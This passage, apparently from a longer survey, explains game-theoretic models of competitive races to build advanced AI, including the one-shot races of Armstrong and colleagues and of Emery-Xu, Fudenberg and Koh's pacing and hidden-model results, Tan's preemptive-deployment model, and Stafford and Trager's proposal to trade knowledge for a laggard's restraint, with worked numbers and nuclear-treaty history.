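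Solving the model with their settings shows how much these switches matter:

| Disaster risk of the strongest version | Leader deploys | Laggard deploys | Level rivals deploy | Chance of disaster over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Nothing | Nothing | Safer version | 4% |
| 18% | Safer version | Nothing | Strongest version | 9% |
| 16% | Strongest version | Strongest version | Strongest version | 17% |
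| 6% | Strongest version | Strongest version | Strongest version | 6% |

Cutting the strongest version's risk from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the chance that the race ends in disaster. Once both states always deploy their strongest version, any further cut makes the race safer, because they have no riskier option left. But even a cut to 6% leaves the race slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

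The leader's first switch is surprising because the version it starts to deploy is no safer than before. It switches because it would now be worse off if the laggard caught up. At 22%, the leader expects that both would be careful once level, and it expects a loss of about 0.22 from that position. At 18%, it expects both to deploy their strongest version, and the expected loss rises to about 0.31. The leader would therefore rather take a 5% risk now than wait and perhaps face that contest.

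The laggard's switch follows from the rule in the one-shot example. Its level-1 attempt is decisive half the time, so at a disaster risk of 17%, about a third of its decisive attempts end in disaster. Its expected loss from waiting is also about a third, so any further improvement in safety makes the gamble worthwhile.

With an enmity of 0.6, the pattern is similar, but the switches happen at higher levels of risk, because it takes more danger to deter states that hate to lose. Oddly, this means a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the overall risk between bitter rivals, since they may already be deploying their strongest technology. Milder rivals are being careful, and a small improvement may tempt them to stop. Stafford and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should sometimes wait until an improvement is large before sharing it with rival powers, or work on making the weaker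 version safer so that states prefer it.

It is doubtful that safety research would make a race more dangerous. The jumps in the table are large partly because a state can choose between only two versions, so a small change in risk can make it switch from one to the other. Modeling Cooperation discuss a related model, with several of the same authors, in which companies choose performance on a continuous scale. A safety improvement can raise total risk in that model too, but only if it applies at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in a particular mathematical way. They consider this highly unlikely in practice, but take more seriously the possibility that competition cancels most or all of the safety benefit.

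Their model also has a limit beyond which extra performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies far below that limit can easily convert safety into performance, but companies already at it can't, so for them a safety improvement reduces the risk. The size of the effect therefore depends on how cautious AI developers are to begin with, and there is little evidence about that. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that explains the economics using the example of an AI lab, leaves open whether the effect is large or small in AI.

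### When rivals don't know the gap

So far, both competitors have known exactly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their one-shot race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Capabilities are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than differences in safety, so cutting corners helps less.

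If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams face the same problem and choose the same safety level, s. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth es to it, so the gain is es × ε/µ. The cost is that the team is less safe by ε whenever it wins, an expected loss of ε/n. The two balance when

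es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

Two teams with µ and e both at 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway, and weaker teams gamble. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

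| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. A team that might be ahead or behind has no special reason to take extra risks. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

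The comparison between private and public knowledge is less clear-cut. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is high only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. When capabilities are public, the risk can be high whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As µ grows, it becomes much less likely that all teams are weak, but the top two are still close fairly often. With two teams and a large µ, doubling µ cuts the risk to about a quarter if knowledge is private but only to about half if it is public.

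At low enmity and a low µ, the order reverses. Most teams are then weak enough to take large risks when they can't see their rivals. If they could, a team with a clear lead would know it was far enough ahead to be careful. Public knowledge therefore helps rivals who turn out to be far apart and harms those who turn out to be close.

Adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public. But if capabilities are private and µ is high enough, it can reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong and therefore careful team.

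### How much a small lead decides

In all three versions, the higher score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this assumption with a degree of luck. Two states have the same payoffs as before, and each state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now only improves the odds. A state's chance of winning is

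1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's. They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2, a 65% chance when m is 6 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The case of two states that know they are level is simple enough to solve by hand. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth es, and the cut costs the state ε/2 because it wins half the time. These balance when s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9:

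| Decisiveness, m | Safety level of two level states | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 89% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% |

When luck matters enough in a race, even equally capable rivals take full precautions, because sacrificing a little safety hardly improves their odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, when capabilities are unknown or private, risk rises with decisiveness wherever there is any risk. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely random one. In their simulations, risk rises steeply at first as decisiveness (m) increases, but falls slightly once m is above 20.

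Luck also changes whether secrecy helps. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. This is mainly because risk falls faster under public knowledge as luck matters more. When states know they are close, each cuts safety because a small cut can greatly improve its chance of winning. If luck weakens that effect, both quickly become more careful. A state that doesn't know its rival's position has less reason to react. If it is weak, it probably faces a stronger rival and still has to take risks to have much of a chance.

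Private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance at any level of decisiveness. States would be better off if they never learned their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this has limited practical use, since a real state is likely to have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to increase as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It was hard to know whether any particular effort would help, and physicists were still publishing their results. If this pattern holds for AI, openness about capabilities would reduce the danger early on and increase it near the end, when rivals can see which of them is about to finish. But decisiveness is difficult to measure, and a developer that mistakenly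 believes the end is near may cut corners for very little gain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their predictions with four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public capabilities and a large or small gap. Their example of a laggard taking risks because it couldn't see its rival is the American missile program of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the claim that uncertainty makes a state hurry, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles without skipping precautions. One case for each combination is also too few to test the model.

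In this model, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state can be mistaken about the size of the gap but can't close it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can close the gap but always knows how large it is. AI developers may face both a changing gap and uncertainty about its size, since one can catch up without its rival noticing. A laggard with a good chance of catching up may be willing to wait, while a leader that can't observe the laggard's progress may be unwilling to.

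In the basic one-shot race, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level affect the risk of disaster, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes.

This happens partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. A state that loses gains little from making its rival's victory safer, especially if it hates that rival. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, states that would take less than full precautions if only the winner's counted choose a safety level 45% lower if both states' precautions count equally. The loser is also more likely to be the weaker state, which tends to take fewer precautions when capabilities are private, so a laggard's carelessness adds to the danger even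 in races it loses.

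## When a leader slows down although a rival may catch up

A leader that slows down to make its systems safer gives its rival time to catch up, and whether this is worth it depends largely on what the rival does after that. Firms in the patent-race models can adjust their effort, but nothing they invent can harm them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a disaster can strike both rivals, but neither controls how fast it learns. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, combines adjustable effort and shared danger in a model where two firms watch each other, choose how fast to develop, and are both at risk if they move too fast.

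### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its capability grows at that speed, so half a time unit at full speed adds 0.5. Development itself costs nothing. Both firms have the same top speed, so the trailing firm can close the gap only if the leader slows down.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety work can handle. It rises at a constant speed, g, which is below the firms' top speed and outside their control. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, there is a hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. It continues during a pause, because the dangerous system still exists, and stops only when safety work has caught up.

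Only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so a laggard adds no danger while it is catching up.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so both firms earn more if they advance together. In their main example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and g is one half. If a firm's capability rises by 0.1, its profits rise by 22%. If its rival's capability rises by 0.1, its profits fall by about 10%.

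### Racing and pacing

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed in every situation.

Under the pacing strategy, a laggard races until it is level with the leader. The leader chooses its best response to a racing laggard. This may mean letting the laggard catch up, either by slowing to the speed of safety work or, if the leader is above the threshold, by stopping. Two level firms race if they are below the threshold and keep to the speed of safety work once they reach it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety work catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

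Firms that are level with each other race when they are far above the threshold because a pause would take too long. They would give up growth and stay exposed to the hazard until safety work caught up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, waiting stops being worthwhile about 0.06 above the threshold. Two firms at full speed reach that point an eighth of a time unit after crossing the threshold. Mutual restraint is therefore much easier to start before the firms cross it than after.

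### Three levels of danger

Whether these strategies are Markov perfect equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example.

When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't. If two level firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 per time unit, which is worth the danger at a hazard below that rate. Each firm can also secure at least the value of joint racing by racing itself, since its profits only increase if its rival goes slower. A firm that had agreed to pace would therefore gain by breaking the agreement.

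When the hazard avoided by slowing down is above 1 per time unit, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. If a leader is at the threshold and its rival always races, the rival's progress will reduce the leader's profits whatever the leader does. The leader therefore compares only the hazard it would avoid with the growth it would lose, which is (1 − g)α, or 1 per time unit. If the hazard is higher, the leader gains by slowing down, even if the rival will keep racing after catching up.

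Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9. Under pacing, profits grow at 0.5 and the firm discounts them at 3, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 for each unit of a level firm's initial profit flow. Racing doubles the growth rate but adds the hazard, so it is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

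Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by matching its speed. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favor pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work is almost as fast as the firms, because racers then stay close to the threshold.

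Firms that remember past behavior can also pace under the threat that if either one stops pacing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. But firms with memory can also coordinate on a riskier plan. If profits grow quickly enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, the firms can earn more by taking turns racing while the other waits than by pacing. This agreed leapfrogging carries a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

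### The leader's side of the bargain

Now suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the effective hazard is again 0.9. If the leader slows to 0.5 while the laggard races, the laggard draws level after 0.2 time units. The leader's profits stay flat until then, because its own progress adds exactly as much as the laggard's takes away. With discounting, those profits are worth 0.150, and the leader's later profits count for 55% of their value at the moment the firms draw level.

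Racing from the start is worth 0.3448 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.150 + 0.55 × 0.40, or about 0.370, if both firms pace once they are level, but only 0.3396 if the rival races on and the leader joins in. The leader should therefore slow down if the rival will pace once level, and otherwise race from the start.

In this example, racing is worth 0.3448 to the leader. Slowing down is worth about 1.5% less than that if the rival doesn't slow down too, and about 7% more if it does. If the leader were unsure what its rival would do, a chance of about 17% that the rival would join in would be enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider this kind of doubt, since firms in equilibrium know each other's strategies, and the threshold would differ with other parameters.

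The size of the lead matters too. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the same calculation gives:

| Leader's lead | Race from the start | Slow down, rival then paces | Slow down, rival races on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 0.337 |
| 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.335 |

Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, the leader races even against a rival that would pace. The leader benefits from slowing down only after the rival has caught up, which takes too long when the lead is large. This gives the laggard a reason to hurry, because a leader is more likely to wait for a rival that is close behind. In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

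A leader that could never be caught would also race at a hazard of 0.9, because slowing down would mean giving up growth of 1 per time unit to avoid a hazard of 0.9, with no prospect of its rival slowing down in return. Between the cutoffs, pacing is profitable for the leader only because the rival also holds back, and the arrangement works partly like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention to slow development could mainly protect incumbent firms. They also assume that a disaster costs firms only their own profits, and point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted society's losses.

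### Hidden models

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability at every moment. But AI companies often use models internally that the public hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

If one firm secretly races while the other paces, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed. The longer the rival takes to notice, the more profitable cheating is and the less effective the threat of a renewed race becomes.

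The longest lag that still permits pacing is easy to find when the hazard is constant. Suppose it is 0.9 and the other numbers are as before. The firm deploys what it secretly built, and for a period of length L its profits grow at 1.5 while its rival is still pacing. Subtracting this growth from the discount rate and the hazard gives a net rate of 2.4. Once the rival is racing, profits grow at 1 and the net rate is 2.9. The total value of cheating, measured from the first such deployment, is

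(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as racing. Its value reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when the lag, L, is about 0.61. The cheating firm would then have a permanent lead of about 0.3, which makes its profits 36% higher than if the two firms were level. With a longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, so pacing breaks down.

The limit depends heavily on the hazard:

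| Hazard | Value of racing | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

When the hazard is only just high enough for pacing, even a short lag undermines it. When the hazard is 1 or higher, secrecy doesn't matter, because each firm would rather pace, whatever its rival is doing.

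These time units have no fixed length. If a discount rate of 3 per unit stands for 10% a year, a unit lasts 30 years. The hazard of 0.9 is then 3% a year, and the longest lag is about 18 years. With a hazard of 2% a year, the longest lag would be less than three years. These figures illustrate how the limit changes, but they are not estimates of how much secrecy an AI agreement could survive.

Internal models are also probably not harmless before deployment. In 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite this assessment as evidence of the gap between internal and public capabilities. If internal models are dangerous, a developer that races in secret bears some of the risk before it earns anything. That should make cheating less attractive, but the danger would also begin before the rival could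 respond.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. In patent races, a lag before rivals see a firm's progress helps a laggard approach the leader unnoticed, whereas here the cheating firm may start level with its rival and use the lag to get ahead.

### When stopping is permanent

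A firm that has slowed down can speed up again, which makes it harder for its rival to trust the slowdown. The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at full speed until they stop, after which they can never restart. In that model, danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops for good, the race has a definite limit. Suppose the firms are level and the hazard has just risen to the point where either would stop if its rival had. Both know that if one stops now, the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. A firm can't count on this if its rival may only be pausing, which helps explain why racing forever can remain an equilibrium when firms can restart.

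A race with a limit can still be dangerous, because competition can carry the technology much further than a single firm would take it. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. With moderately strong competition for market share, firms that are level keep going until time 3.5, by which point the chance of a disaster is 78%. A firm whose rival never got started would stop at about 1.9, when the chance is 44%.

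If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually. But each wants to stop second, so they may overshoot the limit while waiting for news of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In a version where rational firms would stop at once if both did, low trust makes racing forever the only equilibrium. With moderate trust, stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can hurt when trust is moderate. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop, which can tempt both firms not to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. So the companion result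 about hidden models, that shorter lags always help, doesn't apply to every kind of restraint.

### A deployment that ends the race

The pacing results suggest that rivals become more careful as the shared danger grows. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy an AGI, and the first deployment ends the game.

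Let V be the value of a successful AGI, π the chance that it works safely, D the cost of a disaster to each state and I the cost of deploying. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the first state to deploy expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D.

Both expressions contain the same expected loss from a disaster, so that loss cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever V is larger than I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

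Suppose V is 30, π is 80%, I is 10 and the loss from a disaster, D, is 100. The first state to deploy expects a loss of 6 and the other a loss of 20, so each would rather be first. If D is 1,000 instead, the expected losses are 186 and 200, so going first is still better by 14. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which states deploy despite expecting a loss. Here it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000.

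A state that thinks its rival is less careful may even hurry more when the possible disaster is larger. If each state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first appears to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment.

The weak point is that Tan compares deploying only with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If neither state deployed, neither would lose anything yet. If both waited until the chance of success had risen to 90%, with V at 30 and D at 100, the first state would expect a gain of 7 and the second a loss of 10, both better than before. Tan's model lets safety improve with time, but Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the end of the race and leaves the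 value of waiting to future research.

Tan discusses two other models in which both rivals may hold back. In Weeds's (2002) model of research competition, both can delay when the technology is uncertain enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their players decide whether to race at all, while Tan's model describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to press ahead.

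Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger immediately, because only the most advanced system creates risk and the laggard needs time to catch up. The leader can also resume racing if the laggard doesn't cooperate. In Tan's model, a state that holds back doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival deploys instead, and the state gets no later chance to respond. The prospect of a larger disaster encourages restraint only if restraint makes the disaster less likely.

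The papers also differ in what they vary: Fudenberg and Koh raise the probability of a disaster in their model, while Tan raises its severity. A lower chance of success does delay deployment in Tan's model, because the state is less likely to collect the prize. Cutting that chance from 80% to 50% raises the value at which a state deploys from 12.5 to 20.

Tan expects better monitoring to calm the early part of a race, since a state that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end, however, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan's equations don't show this, because the two states in them are always equally capable, but it is a plausible objection to relying on transparency alone. Pacing depends on the laggard being able to take time to catch up safely, and a laggard that expects to lose everything before it catches up has less reason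 to take that time.

### Research effort fixed in advance

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows how much a model leaves out when developers can't respond to a rival catching up. In its model, each of three AI labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share throughout. In the starting scenario, racing labs devote half their computing power to this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, so they are more useful for illustrating the possible benefit of coordination than for estimating the actual risk.

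If only one lab adopts the share it would have under the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way. In this model, a lab can't hold back until its rivals draw level and then agree on a pace with them, or threaten to speed up again if they refuse. The poor results of acting alone therefore don't rule out the kind of conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

Ideal open source is the closest thing to catch-up. If every lab published its findings immediately, all labs would stay level. In the model, they then slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. Level rivals are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, but immediate publication removes the temptation to cut corners because no lab can get ahead by doing so. Real releases would have less effect, since they come late, leave out some research and reach foreign rivals.

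### How much depends on the assumptions

Pacing may be harder to sustain among more than two firms, because every firm capable of passing the threshold has to take part. If two leaders hold to the threshold and a third firm races past them, the danger returns. In the three-lab model, adding competitors increases each lab's incentive to race, and total risk rises in the calibrated cases even when each lab does less research. The limit on permanent stopping in *Racing to Ruin* is less sensitive to the number of firms. Fudenberg and Koh explain that it extends to any number if each firm can see the others stop, because the last one still racing would also want to stop.

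Equal top speeds matter because they let the leader decide how far the technology goes. A laggard with a higher top speed could overtake even a leader at full speed. The leader would then lose less by slowing down, since it couldn't keep its lead anyway, but slowing down would also protect it less. A laggard slower than safety work would never catch a leader that kept pace with that work. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader would then race for the same reason as a leader that can't be caught.

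Firms can also influence safety work, which the basic pacing model rules out. In the three-lab model, quadrupling the computing power for safety research makes learning 1.5 times as fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, raising the speed of safety work from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to lower the upper cutoff to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But each firm benefits from safety work that its rival pays for, so both may do too little. And if researchers need more capable models to make progress on safety, a pause would slow their work too, and the threshold might take much longer to catch up.

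Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that there is no final prize, which may favor restraint more than any of its other assumptions. Firms in the model earn profits indefinitely, so a firm that cheats always has future profits to lose. A firm close to a decisive breakthrough would have less to fear from a renewed race, because its rival might not have time to respond. If both firms expected restraint to break down at that point, each would have more reason to get ahead beforehand. How long restraint lasts would then depend on how much the loser of the race still receives.

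## Deals and restrictions between a leader and a laggard

A leader could offer its rival something to stay behind, instead of waiting for it to draw level as under pacing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a deal in which the leader shares its older discoveries and, in exchange, the laggard gives up the race for the decisive technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

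### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the model, two states build up knowledge of "basic AI", which has everyday uses. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, but may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. Each discovery by the more advanced state has a small chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge the breakthrough will take.

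In the paper's main example, one period of research costs 1, and all other values are in the same unit. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and the failures it may cause reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state if only that state has it, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, which brings the winner 1 per period from then on and lowers the loser's payoff by 4. A payoff one period away counts for 95% as much as the same payoff today.

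Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery short of transformative AI, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to do so, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends permanently and both states race.

While the deal lasts, the leader is certain to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both states suffer half as many failures per period as in a race, because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses technology the leader has already tested.

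Solving the model with these settings gives the value of each option. The figures leave out what the states already know, and the leader's figures apply just after it has made a discovery:

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

The deal holds only when the laggard is two steps behind. At a gap of one step, the laggard is close enough to overtake and would rather race. At a gap of three, the leader would rather withhold its discoveries. It loses about 8.6 in today's terms by sharing a discovery and splitting the everyday benefit, and a laggard that far behind isn't enough of a threat to justify the loss.

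The laggard accepts a deal with negative value to it because racing from two steps behind would be even worse. If losing the race reduced its payoff by 8 per period instead of 4, it would race even from two steps behind, and only a gap of 3 would make a deal possible. A greater fear of defeat therefore widens the gap rivals need before they can make a deal.

If the penalty for losing were only 1, no gap between the two would make a deal possible. The laggard would be willing to concede even when only one step behind, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race to share its discoveries. So a deal may require high stakes, which Stafford and Trager call perhaps the most surprising of their conditions.

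### How everyday benefits change the deal

A laggard with no hope of winning may still do research for its everyday benefits. In the example, a discovery that the leader already has is worth 0.45 per period to the laggard, or about 8.6 in total. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.4, well above the 1.25 cost of the research and its failures, so the laggard keeps doing research no matter how far behind it is.

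When everyday benefits are low enough, a distant laggard drops out without a deal, much as distant followers do in many patent races. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. They also use the term for cases where a distant laggard would keep going but the leader gets it to stop through a sharing deal, because the laggard's failures would hurt the leader more than sharing would.

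When everyday benefits are higher, the leader won't pay a distant laggard, and the gap must be neither too small nor too large. This is the Goldilocks effect. Changing only the everyday benefit in the example gives these results:

| Benefit of a discovery per period | Gaps at which the states can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Any large enough gap, since a distant laggard drops out |
| 0.45 | 2 or more |
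| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

The more profitable ordinary AI becomes, the harder it is to make a deal about transformative AI, because the laggard has more reason to do its own research and the leader gives up more each time it shares. A deal would be much easier if AI were useful mainly as a step towards a decisive breakthrough.

### Why cash may fail

Paying the laggard a single large sum to stop racing doesn't work without a court to enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail, because the gap between the two grows while the laggard isn't racing.

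Suppose a laggard five steps behind would drop out anyway, so the leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard four steps behind knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it would rather race now, while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four steps. The same reasoning applies at three steps and at two, so the states never make the deal. Fudenberg and colleagues use the same kind of backward reasoning to show how a tiny head start can keep a rival out of a patent race.

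Sharing knowledge prevents this by keeping the gap constant. The laggard can return to the race at any time with the same chance it had at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

Cash can work when discoveries are rare, because a laggard four steps behind can expect payments for a long time and may accept this. Stafford and Trager also find cases where cash works and sharing knowledge doesn't. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

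Either side might also cheat in secret. In one extension of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard can then try to overtake while still receiving the leader's older discoveries, although a failure would reveal the research. When the laggard would gain from cheating, the leader refuses the deal from the start. But if transformative AI is far off or failures are likely or costly, the laggard does better to save its money than to cheat.

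In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. This deal can also hold, but less securely, because a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from a broken promise.

These results show that perfect monitoring isn't essential, but they don't solve the practical problem that nobody has a unit for measuring AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, but a fixed two-year delay might mean a small knowledge gap in one period and a huge one in the next.

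### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Some of the objectors were close laggards, and a 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade.

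The superpowers began revising the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 contained new articles on sharing civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in the early 1960s that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons. About 40 countries are now capable of building them, but only nine have them.

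The main objection is that civilian help can spread weapons technology. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow, which suggest that countries receiving nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue and acquire weapons. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons program. Both findings can hold because assistance can make a bomb easier to build while its conditions make building one less attractive. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers required recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, and Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join.

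Another critic, the historian Dane Swango, doubts that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had made no commitment to help the countries that renounced weapons, and that it also shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of assistance was essential for winning over the countries without weapons, whatever the United States intended.

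The case supports the idea that countries will trade one technology for restraint on another. It is weaker evidence for the Goldilocks effect. Close laggards did push the superpowers into concessions, but the treaty offered the same terms to countries that were far from building a bomb. Security guarantees and inspections also mattered, so sharing technology may not have been enough to secure restraint on its own.

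AI may also be harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A sharing deal depends on knowledge that is valuable in everyday use but doesn't bring the laggard much closer to the decisive technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

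### Pausing from behind

A laggard could also stop without waiting for an offer. The leader can then slow down and make its system safer. If the laggard is bound to lose anyway, it may as well lose to a careful leader.

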